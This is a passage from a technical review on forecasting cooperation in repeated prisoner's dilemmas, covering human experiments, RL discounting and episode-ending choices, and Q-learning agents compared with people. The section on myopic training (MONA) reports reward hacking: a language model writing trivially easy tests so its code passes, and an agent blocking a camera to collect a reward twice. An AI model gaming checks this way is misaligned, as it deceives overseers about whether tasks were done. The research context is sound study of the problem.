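| Difficult | 4 | 1.00 | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult | 8 | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy | 4 | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy | 8 | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The researchers chose the payoffs so that the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game had the same basin size. If people cooperated in long games because they found it hard to reason backwards through many rounds, the eight-round game should have produced more first-round cooperation. The difference was not statistically significant, which suggests that longer games increase cooperation mainly by making it more valuable.

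Cooperation unraveled from the end, but slowly. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier every ten supergames. If a player expects the other to start defecting in round seven, the best reply is to start in round six, and the other can then learn to start in round five.

A second kind of learning hid this decline. Beginners often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settled on cooperating until a chosen round, or until the other player defected, and defecting from then on. Across the four games, the share of play that fitted this pattern rose from 60% in the first supergame to 85% in the last. First-round cooperation could therefore rise even as late-round cooperation fell. Embrey and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier experiments seemed to give conflicting results on whether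 experience increases cooperation.

The researchers fitted a learning model to each student, then simulated 1,000 supergames to see where the process would lead. In the easy eight-round game, the simulated players still cooperated in the early rounds after 1,000 supergames, but cooperation had fallen to 20% in round four and 1% in round eight, and was generally still declining. In the other three games, cooperation soon dropped below 10%. A forecast for a game with a known end therefore depends heavily on how long the players have been learning.

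### Removing doubt about the other player

Someone playing against another person has to estimate what the future is worth and guess what the other will do. To isolate the first task, Duffy and colleagues had 100 students play 24 supergames against a computer they knew was using grim trigger. The students saw the computer's move for each round before choosing their own. With T = 120, R = 75 and P = 30, the best policy was to cooperate throughout if δ was above 0.5 and to defect throughout if it was below.

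First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. This is a much stronger response to δ than the pooled data imply for people playing each other, which suggests that doubt about the other player normally weakens the effect of future rounds on cooperation.

Even without that doubt, the students did not play optimally. They opened with cooperation in 48% of supergames, although it was the best choice in only a third of them. Overall, 65% of their choices matched the best policy. About half the students (52) cooperated at least once after they had defected, when the computer was certain to keep defecting. Others cooperated at first and then defected, apparently trying to guess the last round so they could defect without being punished. Students who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection cooperated less often after defecting, but tried more often to guess the last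 round.

Human cooperation rates therefore reflect errors of reasoning as well as doubt about others. Even at δ = 0.7, when people had no doubt about the opponent and cooperating was clearly better for them, they defected on about a quarter of first moves.

### Forecasting for larger groups

The experiment by Boczoń and colleagues on groups of two, four and ten players was also a test of forecasting. Before looking at their own results, they fitted a curve to the pooled two-player data that related cooperation to the basin size. For experienced players, it gave these rates:

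| Basin size | First-round cooperation | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 85% | 72% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 37% |
| 0.69 | 24% | 16% |

For pairs, whose basin size was 0.33, the forecast of first-round cooperation was almost exact, at 50.0% against an observed 50.3%. For larger groups, forecasts from the independent version of the basin size were poor. In groups of four, the forecast was 24% against an observed 3.5% when cooperating cost $9, and 50% against an observed 79% when it cost $1.

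The forecasts for later rounds were better. They missed by 8 points for pairs, 15 points for groups of four facing the $9 cost, 4 points for the other groups of four, and 3 points for groups of ten.

Boczoń and colleagues also changed the size of some groups halfway through a session, from four players to two or the reverse. Players kept to their old habits for a while, but with experience they moved towards the cooperation rates seen in groups that had always been the new size. In another version, a group of four needed only two members to cooperate in order to succeed. People cooperated less in these groups than in ordinary pairs, because each could hope that others would cooperate instead.

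### Predicting sessions that a model has not seen

In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tried to predict average cooperation in a session without using any data on how its participants played. They added newer experiments to the survey's data and left out the one-round games, which gave them 161 sessions and 2,612 participants. Average cooperation over all rounds was 10.5% when δ was below the equilibrium threshold, 18.6% when it was between the equilibrium and risk-dominance thresholds, and 53.6% when it was above both.

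The model has only six parameters. At the start, a simulated player's probability of cooperating depends on how far δ is above or below the risk-dominance threshold. After each supergame, the player becomes more likely to repeat an opening move that earned a high total payoff and less likely to repeat one that earned a negative total. From the second round on, play depends only on the previous round. Players mostly continue cooperating after mutual cooperation and defecting after mutual defection. If their moves differed, each cooperates with a probability of roughly one third.

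The payoffs are scaled so that mutual defection earns zero. A player who is exploited therefore earns a negative total and becomes less likely to open with cooperation, while one who sustains mutual cooperation for many rounds earns a large positive total and becomes more likely to do so. This fits the survey's finding that people were more likely to cooperate after an unusually long supergame.

The researchers fitted the learning model to some sessions and tested it on others. It predicted cooperation at least as well as more complicated machine-learning methods. Its predictions did not noticeably improve when the simulated players were allowed to differ in how they learned. Every method did worse on combinations of payoffs and δ absent from the data it was fitted to, but the learning model did best on them.

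As a rule of thumb from this work, cooperation tends to rise during a session when δ is more than 0.15 above the risk-dominance threshold, and to fall when δ is below the threshold. In between, the outcome depends heavily on chance. In simulations of such games, 90% of sessions ended with cooperation anywhere between 0% and 79%, even after 10,000 supergames. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder therefore advise caution about experiments in this range with only a few sessions.

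### A worked forecast

Suppose two experienced players face T = 60, R = 45, P = 25 and S = 15, with δ = 0.7. The equilibrium threshold is 15/35 = 0.43 and the risk-dominance threshold is 25/45 = 0.56, so cooperation passes both tests. The basin size is

10/(20/0.3 − 35 + 10) = 0.24

On the curve fitted by Boczoń and colleagues, 0.24 lies between the points at 0.04 and 0.33. A straight line between them gives first-round cooperation of 61%.

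A regression in the survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette offers a second estimate. It uses δ, the scaled gain from defecting, g = 15/20 = 0.75, and the scaled loss from being exploited, ℓ = 10/20 = 0.5. For the fifteenth supergame, the regression gives

z = −0.710 − 0.391g − 0.361ℓ + 2.186δ = 0.35

The forecast is 64%, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the most similar game in the 2011 experiment, with R = 40, δ = 0.75 and a basin size of 0.27, cooperation averaged 61%. A forecast of 62% is therefore reasonable for the first round, with somewhat less cooperation in later rounds.

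For the six games of the 2011 experiment, the regression's predictions differ from the cooperation rates over all supergames by about 9 percentage points on average. The largest error is for R = 40 and δ = 0.5, where the regression predicts 42% and the students cooperated 19% of the time. These games were among the data used to fit the regression, so errors for a new game are likely to be larger. Allowing 15 points either way seems sensible, which gives a range of 47% to 77% for the average of many sessions.

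A single session could fall well outside that range, because δ is only 0.14 above the risk-dominance threshold, within the range where chance matters most. The same payoffs at other values of δ give different forecasts:

| δ | Distance from risk-dominance threshold | Basin size | Forecast from basin size | Forecast from regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.06 | 0.67 | 25% | 46% |
| 0.7 | +0.14 | 0.24 | 61% | 64% |
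| 0.9 | +0.34 | 0.06 | 83% | 78% |

At δ = 0.5 the two methods disagree, and the lower figure is more credible because cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, as in the game where the regression made its worst error. At δ = 0.9 the methods roughly agree, and cooperation should grow with experience. At δ = 0.7 they agree even more closely, but only about the average, so testing this forecast would take many separate sessions.

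## Working out how much future a training run provides

In experiments with people, the researcher announces δ before play begins, but in a training run the forecaster has to work it out from several settings. These include the discount factor γ and the settings that determine when an episode ends (an episode is one stretch of play between resets, here one supergame), whether the agent can see the end coming, and which rewards count towards which move. Together they determine the effective discount factor, which is the weight that training actually places on the next round. This is the value of δ to use in the formulas for the thresholds and the basin size.

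### Discounting and random endings multiply

Suppose R = 32, γ = 0.9, and the game continues after each round with probability 0.9. The next round's reward is multiplied by γ and arrives only if the game continues, so its weight is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The round after that has a weight of 0.81².

A Q-learning agent's updates give the same number. If the next situation is worth 200, the update target is 32 + 0.9 × 200 = 212 when the game continues and 32 when it ends. The average target is 0.9 × 212 + 0.1 × 32 = 194, which equals 32 + 0.81 × 200.

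The true figure for this run is 0.81, which for R = 32 is above the equilibrium threshold (0.72) but just below the risk-dominance threshold (0.816). Counting only γ, or only the random ending, would give 0.9, well above both thresholds.

| γ | Chance of another round | Effective discount factor | Expected further rounds, weighted | Basin size, R = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.22 |
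| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 4.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 2.1 | 1 |

γ multiplies in the same way with other probabilities that stand between a move and its consequences. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, study learning agents in a dilemma where cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. When the same two agents keep meeting, grim trigger satisfies their stability condition if γ > c/b, which is the equilibrium threshold for those payoffs. When agents meet changing partners and judge them by reputation, and can see a partner's reputation only with probability q, the condition becomes γq > c/b.

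The multiplication assumes that the chance of ending is the same whatever the players do. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a constant γ can misrepresent endings that depend on the agent's actions. Suppose a partner leaves after any defection, and the agent earns nothing afterwards. With R = 32, steady cooperation earns at least as much as a single defection when 32/(1 − δ) ≥ 50, so the threshold falls from 0.72 to 0.36. Adding 100 points to every payoff would lower it further, to 0.12, but would not change the threshold in the ordinary game.

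The chance of ending may also vary from round to round. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) gives the general rule that, without discounting, the weight on a round is the probability that the episode reaches it. Suppose an episode lasts either five or fifteen rounds with equal probability. Another round is certain to follow each of the first four, but the fifth has only a one-half chance of being followed by a sixth. If the episode does continue, every round through the fifteenth is certain. No single effective discount factor describes such a run, so the forecaster has to compare payoffs round by round.

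### A last round the agent can see

Now let every episode last exactly ten rounds, and give the agent the round number along with the last moves. With a known length, γ can be 1 without the total growing for ever. Take R = 40 and work backwards:

- In round 10 there is no later round to lose, so both agents defect, as in a one-round game, and the round is worth 25.
- In round 9, the next round brings 25 whatever happens now. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth 50 + 25 = 75 and cooperating 40 + 25 = 65. Against a defector the totals are 50 and 37. Both agents defect again.
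- In round 1, the nine later rounds bring 225 whatever happens now. Defecting is worth 275 against a cooperator and 250 against a defector, while cooperating is worth 265 and 237.

Both agents defect throughout and earn 250 points each, when they could have earned 400. Cooperation fails because no later round depends on the present move, even though the next round counts in full until round 10. A forecaster who puts γ = 1 into the threshold formulas would therefore get the wrong answer.

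A learner has to discover this sequence by trial. Two agents that cooperate until the last round and then defect earn 385 points each. If one starts defecting in round 9 while the other waits until round 10, it earns 395. Once both defect from round 9, either can again gain 10 points by starting in round 8. People also shift towards earlier defection, and they do it slowly. A Q-learning agent also has more to learn than before, because its table grows from eight entries to 74, with two for the first round and eight for each of the other nine.

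Learners pick up moves that help only at the end. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to cover as much distance as possible in 300 steps. When the robot could see the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, even though the fall would have stopped it if the run had continued. A robot that could not see the time never learned to do this. Defecting in round 10 has the same structure, because the other agent could retaliate only in a later round, which is never played.

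### A last round the agent cannot see

An agent that remembers only one round and cannot see the round number cannot tell round 3 from round 10. Pardo and colleagues explain that such an agent experiences the fixed ending as a random one. In the repeated dilemma, the four situations that can follow a round of play occur in rounds 2 to 10. If the agents always cooperate, they visit the situation "both cooperated" nine times per game, and the game ends after one of those visits, so the continuation probability there is 8/9. With γ = 0.9, the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.80.

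This apparent chance of ending depends on how the agents play. If two agents tend to cooperate early and defect late, more episodes end after mutual defection than after mutual cooperation. The agents then learn that cooperation has a longer future than defection, even though every episode lasts ten rounds.

The learning method also affects how much future an agent learns to expect. Q-learning updates each estimate from the estimate for the next situation, so it in effect applies a one-in-nine chance of ending anew after every round. With γ = 1, that implies eight further rounds on average, while the true average over rounds 2 to 10 is four. Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the error in a small grid world with three-step episodes, where a Q-learning agent without a clock headed for goals it had no time to reach.

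Methods that add up the rewards actually received until the end of the episode do not make this mistake. With these methods, the ten-round game with γ = 0.9 has 2.9 weighted further rounds on average, the same as a game with a random ending and δ = 0.74. This is just above the 2.57 that cooperation requires when R = 32.

Hidden endings can also destabilise training. In Pardo and colleagues' control tasks, agents that could not see how much time remained often learned well at first with γ = 0.99 and then stopped improving. With γ = 1, their performance often collapsed because situations that looked identical led to very different total rewards.

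### Stopping an episode without ending the game

Developers often stop an episode only to reset the environment and give the agent more varied experience. The last update can then either treat the stop as the end of the game and count only the last reward, or add γ times the estimated value of the next situation, as after any other round. Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimate whenever the task itself has no time limit.

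In the repeated dilemma, this choice can move a training run across a threshold. If the program adds the estimate, stopping an episode doesn't reduce the weight of the future, so the effective discount factor is γ however short the episodes are. The table compares four treatments of the same ten rounds, with γ = 0.9 and R = 32. The hidden cases assume agents that remember one round.

| Treatment of round 10 | Effective discount factor | Where that leaves cooperation |
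|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the round number, and the game ends | No single value | Unravels from the last round |
| The number is hidden, and the method adds up actual rewards | 0.74 | Just above the equilibrium threshold |
| The number is hidden, and Q-learning counts the stop as the end | 0.80 | Just below risk dominance |
| The number is hidden, and Q-learning adds the estimated value of later rounds | 0.90 | Above both thresholds |

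Pardo and colleagues note that if short episodes always start in the same place, the agent may never visit the situations whose values it needs to estimate, so they suggest varying the starting point. The problem is mild in a dilemma with one round of memory, because an exploring agent can reach all four situations by round 2.

### Which rewards count towards a move

A game can last ten thousand rounds and still have an effective discount factor of zero if the training method scores each move only by the payoff of its own round. Defecting then always scores higher, as in a one-round game. The partner's retaliation lowers the scores of the agent's later moves, but not the score of the defection that provoked it. A developer could cause this by accident, for example by splitting a conversation between two language models into separate training examples and rewarding each reply only with its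 immediate payoff.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, goes to the opposite extreme. It samples several attempts at the same task, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. If the reward is the total over a ten-round dilemma, the credit for a first-round defection that leads to nine rounds of punishment is based on a total of 275 points, compared with 400 for steady cooperation. Later rounds count in full, so the effective discount factor is 1 up to the end of the episode.

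Sharing credit across all rounds adds noise, because each move is also credited for rounds it could not affect. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes this kind of training as simple and robust but slow to pass credit back to early steps that mattered. This slowness matters in a repeated dilemma because the early moves have the most future reward at stake.

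*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that discounting does not change the objective if episodes have a fixed length and give a single reward at the end. For example, if a developer gives each agent its ten-round total after round 10, γ = 0.9 shrinks every possible total by the same factor, so the ranking of strategies stays the same. A forecaster who took γ = 0.9 from the configuration file and used it as δ would underestimate how much future the training run provides.

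Between these extremes, some methods give each turn its own reward and discount the rewards of later turns. The discount can hurt performance on long tasks. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to complete tasks across several apps, such as rearranging a user's alarms. One method they tested discounted later turns with γ = 0.95, so that a reward twenty turns away counted for 36% of its value. With their largest model, this method completed 57% of one set of test tasks, compared with 75% for GRPO. They traced the shortfall to the discount, which led models to make shorter attempts and fail at the harder tasks.

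Even ample credit for later rounds does not guarantee cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each move received credit for later rounds at γ = 0.9, which in round 1 amounts to 5.5 weighted further rounds. Grim trigger requires only one to sustain cooperation, yet ordinary training ended in mutual defection. The fixed length may not explain this, although the models saw earlier turns and could have learned when the game would end. Piche and colleagues report finding no difference between fixed and random lengths, but only in a footnote and without figures.

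### Deliberately short-sighted training

Some researchers set the effective discount factor to zero on purpose. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", does this to stop agents from learning multi-step plans that earn a high reward in ways their developers would reject. Each action earns credit only for its own step, but that step's reward can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, provided that the overseer recognizes the preparation as useful.

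In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training also rewarded the test-writing step when the code passed, and the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. MONA rewarded the test-writing step only for the quality of the tests. Measured reward was lower, but the code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

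Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon directly in another experiment. An agent in a grid world earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, after which a camera ended the episode. The agent could earn the reward twice by blocking the camera with one box. It learned to do this when trained with a longer horizon, but not when training credited each step with only its own reward and accurate approval. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

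MONA limits long-term planning because the agent plans only as well as its overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a blunder, and an overseer would hardly have approved it. The researchers expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training, almost by definition, and in early 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time.

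For two pricing agents, short-sighted training would remove the reward for using retaliation to keep prices high, but also for plans that customers might welcome, such as cutting prices now to win repeat business. For two fishing crews, it would remove the reason to spare the stock, unless an overseer supplied one. With R = 40, an approval bonus of more than 13 points for each modest catch makes cooperating the better move whatever the other crew does. The agents would then cooperate because of the bonus, not the shadow of the future, and would have no reason to stop when exploited.

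How much future a training run provides also depends on how the approval is calculated. In a loan-assessment task, Farquhar and colleagues scored a model's first step by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and measuring the result, and the unwanted multi-step behaviour returned. In a repeated dilemma, an overseer who scores a move by simulating the remaining rounds likewise makes the reward for that move depend on later rounds.

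Training can also shorten the horizon without removing it, by counting rewards from the next few rounds and ignoring later ones. If the agent expects both players to keep their strategies, three further rounds at full weight are enough for R = 32. The window moves forward with each round, so the agent never reaches a last round from which cooperation could unravel. Farquhar and colleagues caution that intermediate horizons have hard-to-predict effects, because each step's reward then depends on how later steps are learning to act.

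### How much history the agent sees

The weight on later rounds matters only if what happens in those rounds depends on the current move. Agents with no memory cannot retaliate, so the threshold formulas do not apply to them, even at γ = 0.95.

Seeing more than one past round has a small and uneven effect on cooperation. With R = 40 and γ = 0.9, Kasberger and colleagues found cooperation rates of 39%, 42% and 21% for Q-learning agents that saw one, two and three past rounds. Across all their settings, a second round of history raised cooperation by about one percentage point, while increasing γ by 0.1 raised it by almost ten.

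An agent that sees the whole transcript can also count the rounds, so it can tell when a fixed ending is near even if the round number is left out of its input. Varying the number of rounds at random prevents this.

### The horizon in training and the horizon in use

The effective discount factor describes the game in which an agent learned, which may differ from the game it later plays. If a Q-learning agent stops updating its table after training, its strategy stays the same when the horizon changes. An agent that learned grim trigger in long games will cooperate even in a one-round game, where defecting has a higher payoff. One that learned to defect in short episodes will keep defecting in a partnership that lasts for years. A forecaster can therefore use the training horizon to predict the strategy, and the horizon in use to calculate the strategy's payoff.

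A training episode can be much shorter than the future an agent learns to act for. Pardo and colleagues trained their one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps, adding the estimated value of later steps whenever an episode stopped, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. The robot that threw itself forward at the end of 300 steps had not learned to act as if the task went on, and it would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

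If the agent keeps learning after deployment, its behaviour can drift towards what earns reward under the new horizon. Its effective discount factor is then γ times the continuation probability in deployment. A language model may also respond to a horizon stated in its prompt.

Most of the evidence on endings and cut-offs comes from single agents in control tasks. It shows how these settings change what an agent learns, but not how much they change cooperation between two learners.

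| Setting | Direction of the effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher γ | Raises the effective discount factor in proportion | Algebra; stability conditions and simulations by Geng and colleagues; Q-learning experiments by Kasberger and colleagues |
| Higher chance of ending after each round | Lowers it, by multiplying γ | Algebra |
| Fixed length, round visible | Removes the basis for cooperation, from the last round backwards | Backward induction; end-of-episode behaviour in Pardo and colleagues |
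| Fixed length, round hidden | Acts like a random ending; shorter episodes lower the factor | Derivation above; grid-world and control tasks in Pardo and colleagues |
| Estimating later value at a cut-off | Raises it to γ | Control tasks in Pardo and colleagues; not dilemmas |
| Crediting a move only with its own round | Sets it to zero | By definition; effects on planning in Farquhar and colleagues |
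| Crediting every move with the game's total | Sets it to 1 within the episode | Follows from how GRPO assigns credit |
| One final reward after a fixed length | Makes γ irrelevant | Proof in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* |
| No history | Leaves the factor unchanged but makes retaliation impossible | Follows from the definition of a strategy |
| Two or three rounds of history instead of one | Leaves the factor unchanged; small, uneven effect on cooperation | Q-learning experiments by Kasberger and colleagues |
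| A different horizon in use | No effect on a strategy that has stopped learning and cannot see the horizon | Follows from the fixed table |

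## Forecasting what Q-learning agents will do

Human data can reliably predict how learning algorithms will behave only if the two behave alike in the same games. Kasberger and colleagues tested this in twelve games, which combined three values of R with four of δ and kept the other payoffs at T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. They trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning agents in each game.

Every pair played one unbroken supergame, so the effective discount factor was γ. The agents remembered one round. Their exploration rate started near 1 and halved about every 1,330 rounds, so an agent would visit each entry in its table about 20 times through random moves alone. Training stopped once neither agent had changed its preferred move in any situation for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds, whichever came first. The researchers then switched off learning and exploration and recorded another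 1,000 rounds.

The human data for eight of the games came mostly from earlier experiments, including those of Dal Bó and Fréchette. In new sessions in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, 240 participants played the other four games, which had R = 40 or 48 and δ = 0.9 or 0.95. Each participant played up to 15 supergames with randomly drawn partners.

### Cooperation in the same twelve games

The table lists the games from largest to smallest basin size. The cooperation rates cover all rounds and, for people, all supergames.

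| R | δ | Basin size | People | Q-learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 8% | 0% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 19% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 21% | 0% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 45% | 3% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 60% | 0.35% |
| 32 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 36% | 9% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 68% | 31% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 52% | 38% |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 80% | 39% |
| 48 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 89% | 66% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 83% | 55% |
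| 48 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 88% | 60% |

People cooperated more than the agents in every game, averaging 54% against the agents' 25%. The gap was widest at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where cooperation is comfortably risk-dominant. People cooperated in 60% of rounds there, but the agents almost never did.

The basin size nevertheless ranks the games by cooperation about as well for agents as for people, with a rank correlation of −0.96 for the agents and −0.93 for people. But the basin has to be smaller for agents to cooperate most of the time. On the curve that Boczoń and colleagues fitted to human data, first-round cooperation reaches 50% at a basin size of about 0.33. The agents cooperated in more than half of rounds only in the three games with a basin size of 0.06 or less.

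One likely reason is that the agents first learn to defect and have to unlearn it later. At the start of training both agents move almost at random, so neither retaliates. When R = 40, defecting against a random partner earns an average of 37.5 points a round, while cooperating earns 26. Kasberger and colleagues point out that people, by contrast, arrive with a lifetime's experience of cooperating and can infer each other's intentions.

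The human averages also include beginners, whereas the researchers measured the agents only after training. At R = 48 and δ = 0.9, people cooperated in 73% of rounds in their first supergame and 99% in their last, so the agents' 66% is further below the rate for experienced people than below the human average.

Four of the twelve gaps were not statistically significant, including one of 41 points at R = 40 and δ = 0.9. The agents averaged 39% cooperation in that game, with a standard deviation across runs of 45 points. The maximum for that average is 49, so most runs must have ended in nearly complete cooperation or nearly complete defection. A gap that large could miss significance because the test compares ranks, and a fully cooperative run ranks above a group of people who cooperate 80% of the time. A developer who trains a single pair in this game should expect a result near one of the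 two extremes.

### Other comparisons of people and Q-learners

*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) compares Q-learning agents with the human data from Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey. The agents remembered one round and explored at a constant rate. The correlations between their cooperation rates and people's were consistently above 0.8. In the table above, the twelve pairs of rates have a correlation of 0.87 but differ by an average of 29 points. A forecaster can infer from a high correlation that both groups respond to the same incentives, but not how much either will cooperate.

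Schaefer also proposes an alternative to the basin size. Imagine a large population in which some players use grim trigger and the rest always defect, and the more successful strategy spreads. The basin size is the share of grim-trigger players at which the population tips from defection towards cooperation. Schaefer's index divides the total pull towards cooperation above that point by the total pull towards defection below it. Schaefer argues that this captures information the basin size leaves out. If p is the basin size, however, the index works out as

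(1 − p)³(1 + p)/[p³(2 − p)]

so it ranks games exactly as the basin size does.

Schaefer adds a cut-off that varies with δ. For people, Schaefer tests whether cooperation emerges as the index approaches δ/(1 − δ), the expected number of further rounds. This cut-off corresponds to a basin size of 0.50 at δ = 0.5, 0.40 at δ = 0.75 and 0.31 at δ = 0.9. For Q-learners, the cut-off also depends on the learning rate and the exploration rate.

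Marta Boczoń, Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson address the same question in a 2024 working paper, *Lab to Algorithms*. Their Q-learning agents had two internal states instead of a record of the last round. According to Kasberger and colleagues, these agents also cooperated less as the basin size grew. They cooperated more when each update changed only the entry for the move the agent made, as in the Q-learning described so far, than when it also changed the entry for the other move.

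### Why a longer future reduced cooperation

At R = 48, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 reduced the agents' cooperation from 66% to 60%. The cause was a previously undocumented strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift. An agent using it cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate in half the rounds.

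As δ rose, the share of agents using win-shift, lose-shift increased from 56% to 64%, while the combined share using tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation or win-stay, lose-shift fell from 34% to 23%. If the first group cooperates half the time and the second group all the time, these shares imply that cooperation fell from 62% to 55%, which is close to the observed fall.

Win-shift, lose-shift is never an equilibrium. When the agent is due to cooperate, its partner will defect in the next round whatever the agent does now, so defecting earns the agent 50 points instead of 48 without lowering its later payoffs. The stability analysis by Geng and colleagues therefore rules out the strategy when exploration is rare.

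Q-learning can still arrive at it, because the agent revises only the entry for the move it has just made. With R = 48 and γ = 0.9, the process can run as follows:

1. As exploration fades, both agents defect in every situation and earn 25 points a round. The value of defecting after mutual defection sinks towards 250. The value of cooperating there changes only when an agent tries it, so it may still be higher from earlier in training.
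2. Once the value of defecting falls below the value of cooperating, the agent tries cooperation. If its partner still defects, the agent earns 12 points and soon goes back to defecting. If both agents switch at about the same time, each earns 48 and cooperation's value rises.
3. Both agents still defect after mutual cooperation, which returns them to mutual defection, where they cooperate again. The value of being at that point in the cycle climbs towards 371.
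4. Defecting on the cooperating partner would really be worth 373. But the agent's estimate of what follows such a defection may date from the period when both always defected. With that old figure of 250, defecting appears to be worth only 50 + 0.9 × 250 = 275, so the agent keeps cooperating. When exploration stops, the mistake becomes permanent.

The less an agent gains by defecting, the more accurate its old estimate must become before it abandons the cycle. With R = 48, defecting gains only 2 points, so even a small error can keep it from looking better. If the rest of the table stays fixed and the learning rate is 0.15, the agent must update the old estimate 24 times before defecting looks better. With R = 40, defecting gains 10 points and 12 updates are enough. This fits the results at γ = 0.9, where 56% of agents used the strategy with R = 48 but only 7% with R = 40. Raising γ to 0.95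 increases the number of updates for R = 48 from 24 to 29, because the old estimate then starts further from the correct value.

The mechanism resembles the cycles of the memoryless agents in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, which also start cooperating when their estimated value of defection drops. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that optimistic starting values can also help agents move from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift.

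The fall in cooperation at R = 48 depends on the training set-up. Kasberger and colleagues tried six ways of setting the starting values, and cooperation fell as δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95 only with the two that gave the lowest values. With the other four, it rose by between half a point and eight points. It also rose when exploration faded more slowly. A forecaster should therefore not expect a longer future to generally reduce cooperation, even when R is high.

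### Different strategies behind similar rates

Even where people and agents both cooperate often, they use different strategies. The table gives the share using each strategy at δ = 0.95. The human figures for tit-for-tat and grim trigger include variants with longer memories, such as ones that defect only after two defections in a row.

| Strategy | People, R = 40 | Agents, R = 40 | People, R = 48 | Agents, R = 48 |
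|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 83% | 19% | 44% | 6% |
| Grim trigger | 12% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0% | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | 0% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 13% | 0% | 7% |
| Always defect | 3% | 23% | 3% | 3% |
| Other | 2% | 17% | 3% | 10% |

The researchers read the agents' strategies directly from their tables but had to infer the human strategies from play. To check that this did not create the difference between agents and humans, they made some agents deviate at random moments and inferred their strategies from the responses. These inferred strategies were close to those read from the tables.

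The zero for grim trigger partly reflects how the researchers classified the agents. They counted an agent whose table contained grim trigger as using it only if training had ended in mutual cooperation. Otherwise the agent would defect forever, so they counted it as always defecting. Some agents learned grim trigger, but under partner matching hardly any pair used it to sustain cooperation. When agents changed partners within groups of ten, it became the main cooperative strategy.

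People mostly make their cooperation conditional on the other player's cooperation. An agent using win-shift, lose-shift responds the same way whether its partner has just cooperated with it or exploited it, so the prospect of later rounds gives the partner no reason to cooperate. If these agents mostly play each other, their cycles account for about 32 of the 60 percentage points of cooperation at R = 48 and δ = 0.95, the game with the highest reward and the longest future. More than half of the cooperation in that game would then not depend on retaliation.

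The strategy is also easy to exploit. At R = 48, two agents using it average 36.5 points a round. An opponent that always defects against such an agent averages 37.5, earning 50 and 25 in alternate rounds. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, the same opponent would earn 25 a round after the first.

### More exploration and longer memory

Kasberger and colleagues also let exploration fade about fifty times more slowly, so that an agent would reach each entry in its Q-table through random moves about 1,000 times instead of 20. In another variant, they kept the exploration rate from falling below 5% during training, a version of the constant exploration that Meylahn and Schäfer analyse. The table gives the cooperation rates after training for the seven games in which the original agents cooperated in more than 5% of rounds.

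| R | δ | People | Original agents | Slow fade | At least 5% exploration | Slow fade, two rounds of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.9 | 36% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 68% | 31% | 27% | 16% | 3% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 52% | 38% | 8% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 40 | 0.9 | 80% | 39% | 20% | 3% | 17% |
| 48 | 0.9 | 89% | 66% | 81% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 83% | 55% | 85% | 74% | 97% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 88% | 60% | 91% | 92% | 100% |

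More exploration widened the differences in cooperation between games. Cooperation fell in the four games with a basin size of 0.09 or more and rose in the three with a basin size of 0.06 or less. In the most favourable games, the agents now cooperated more than people did.

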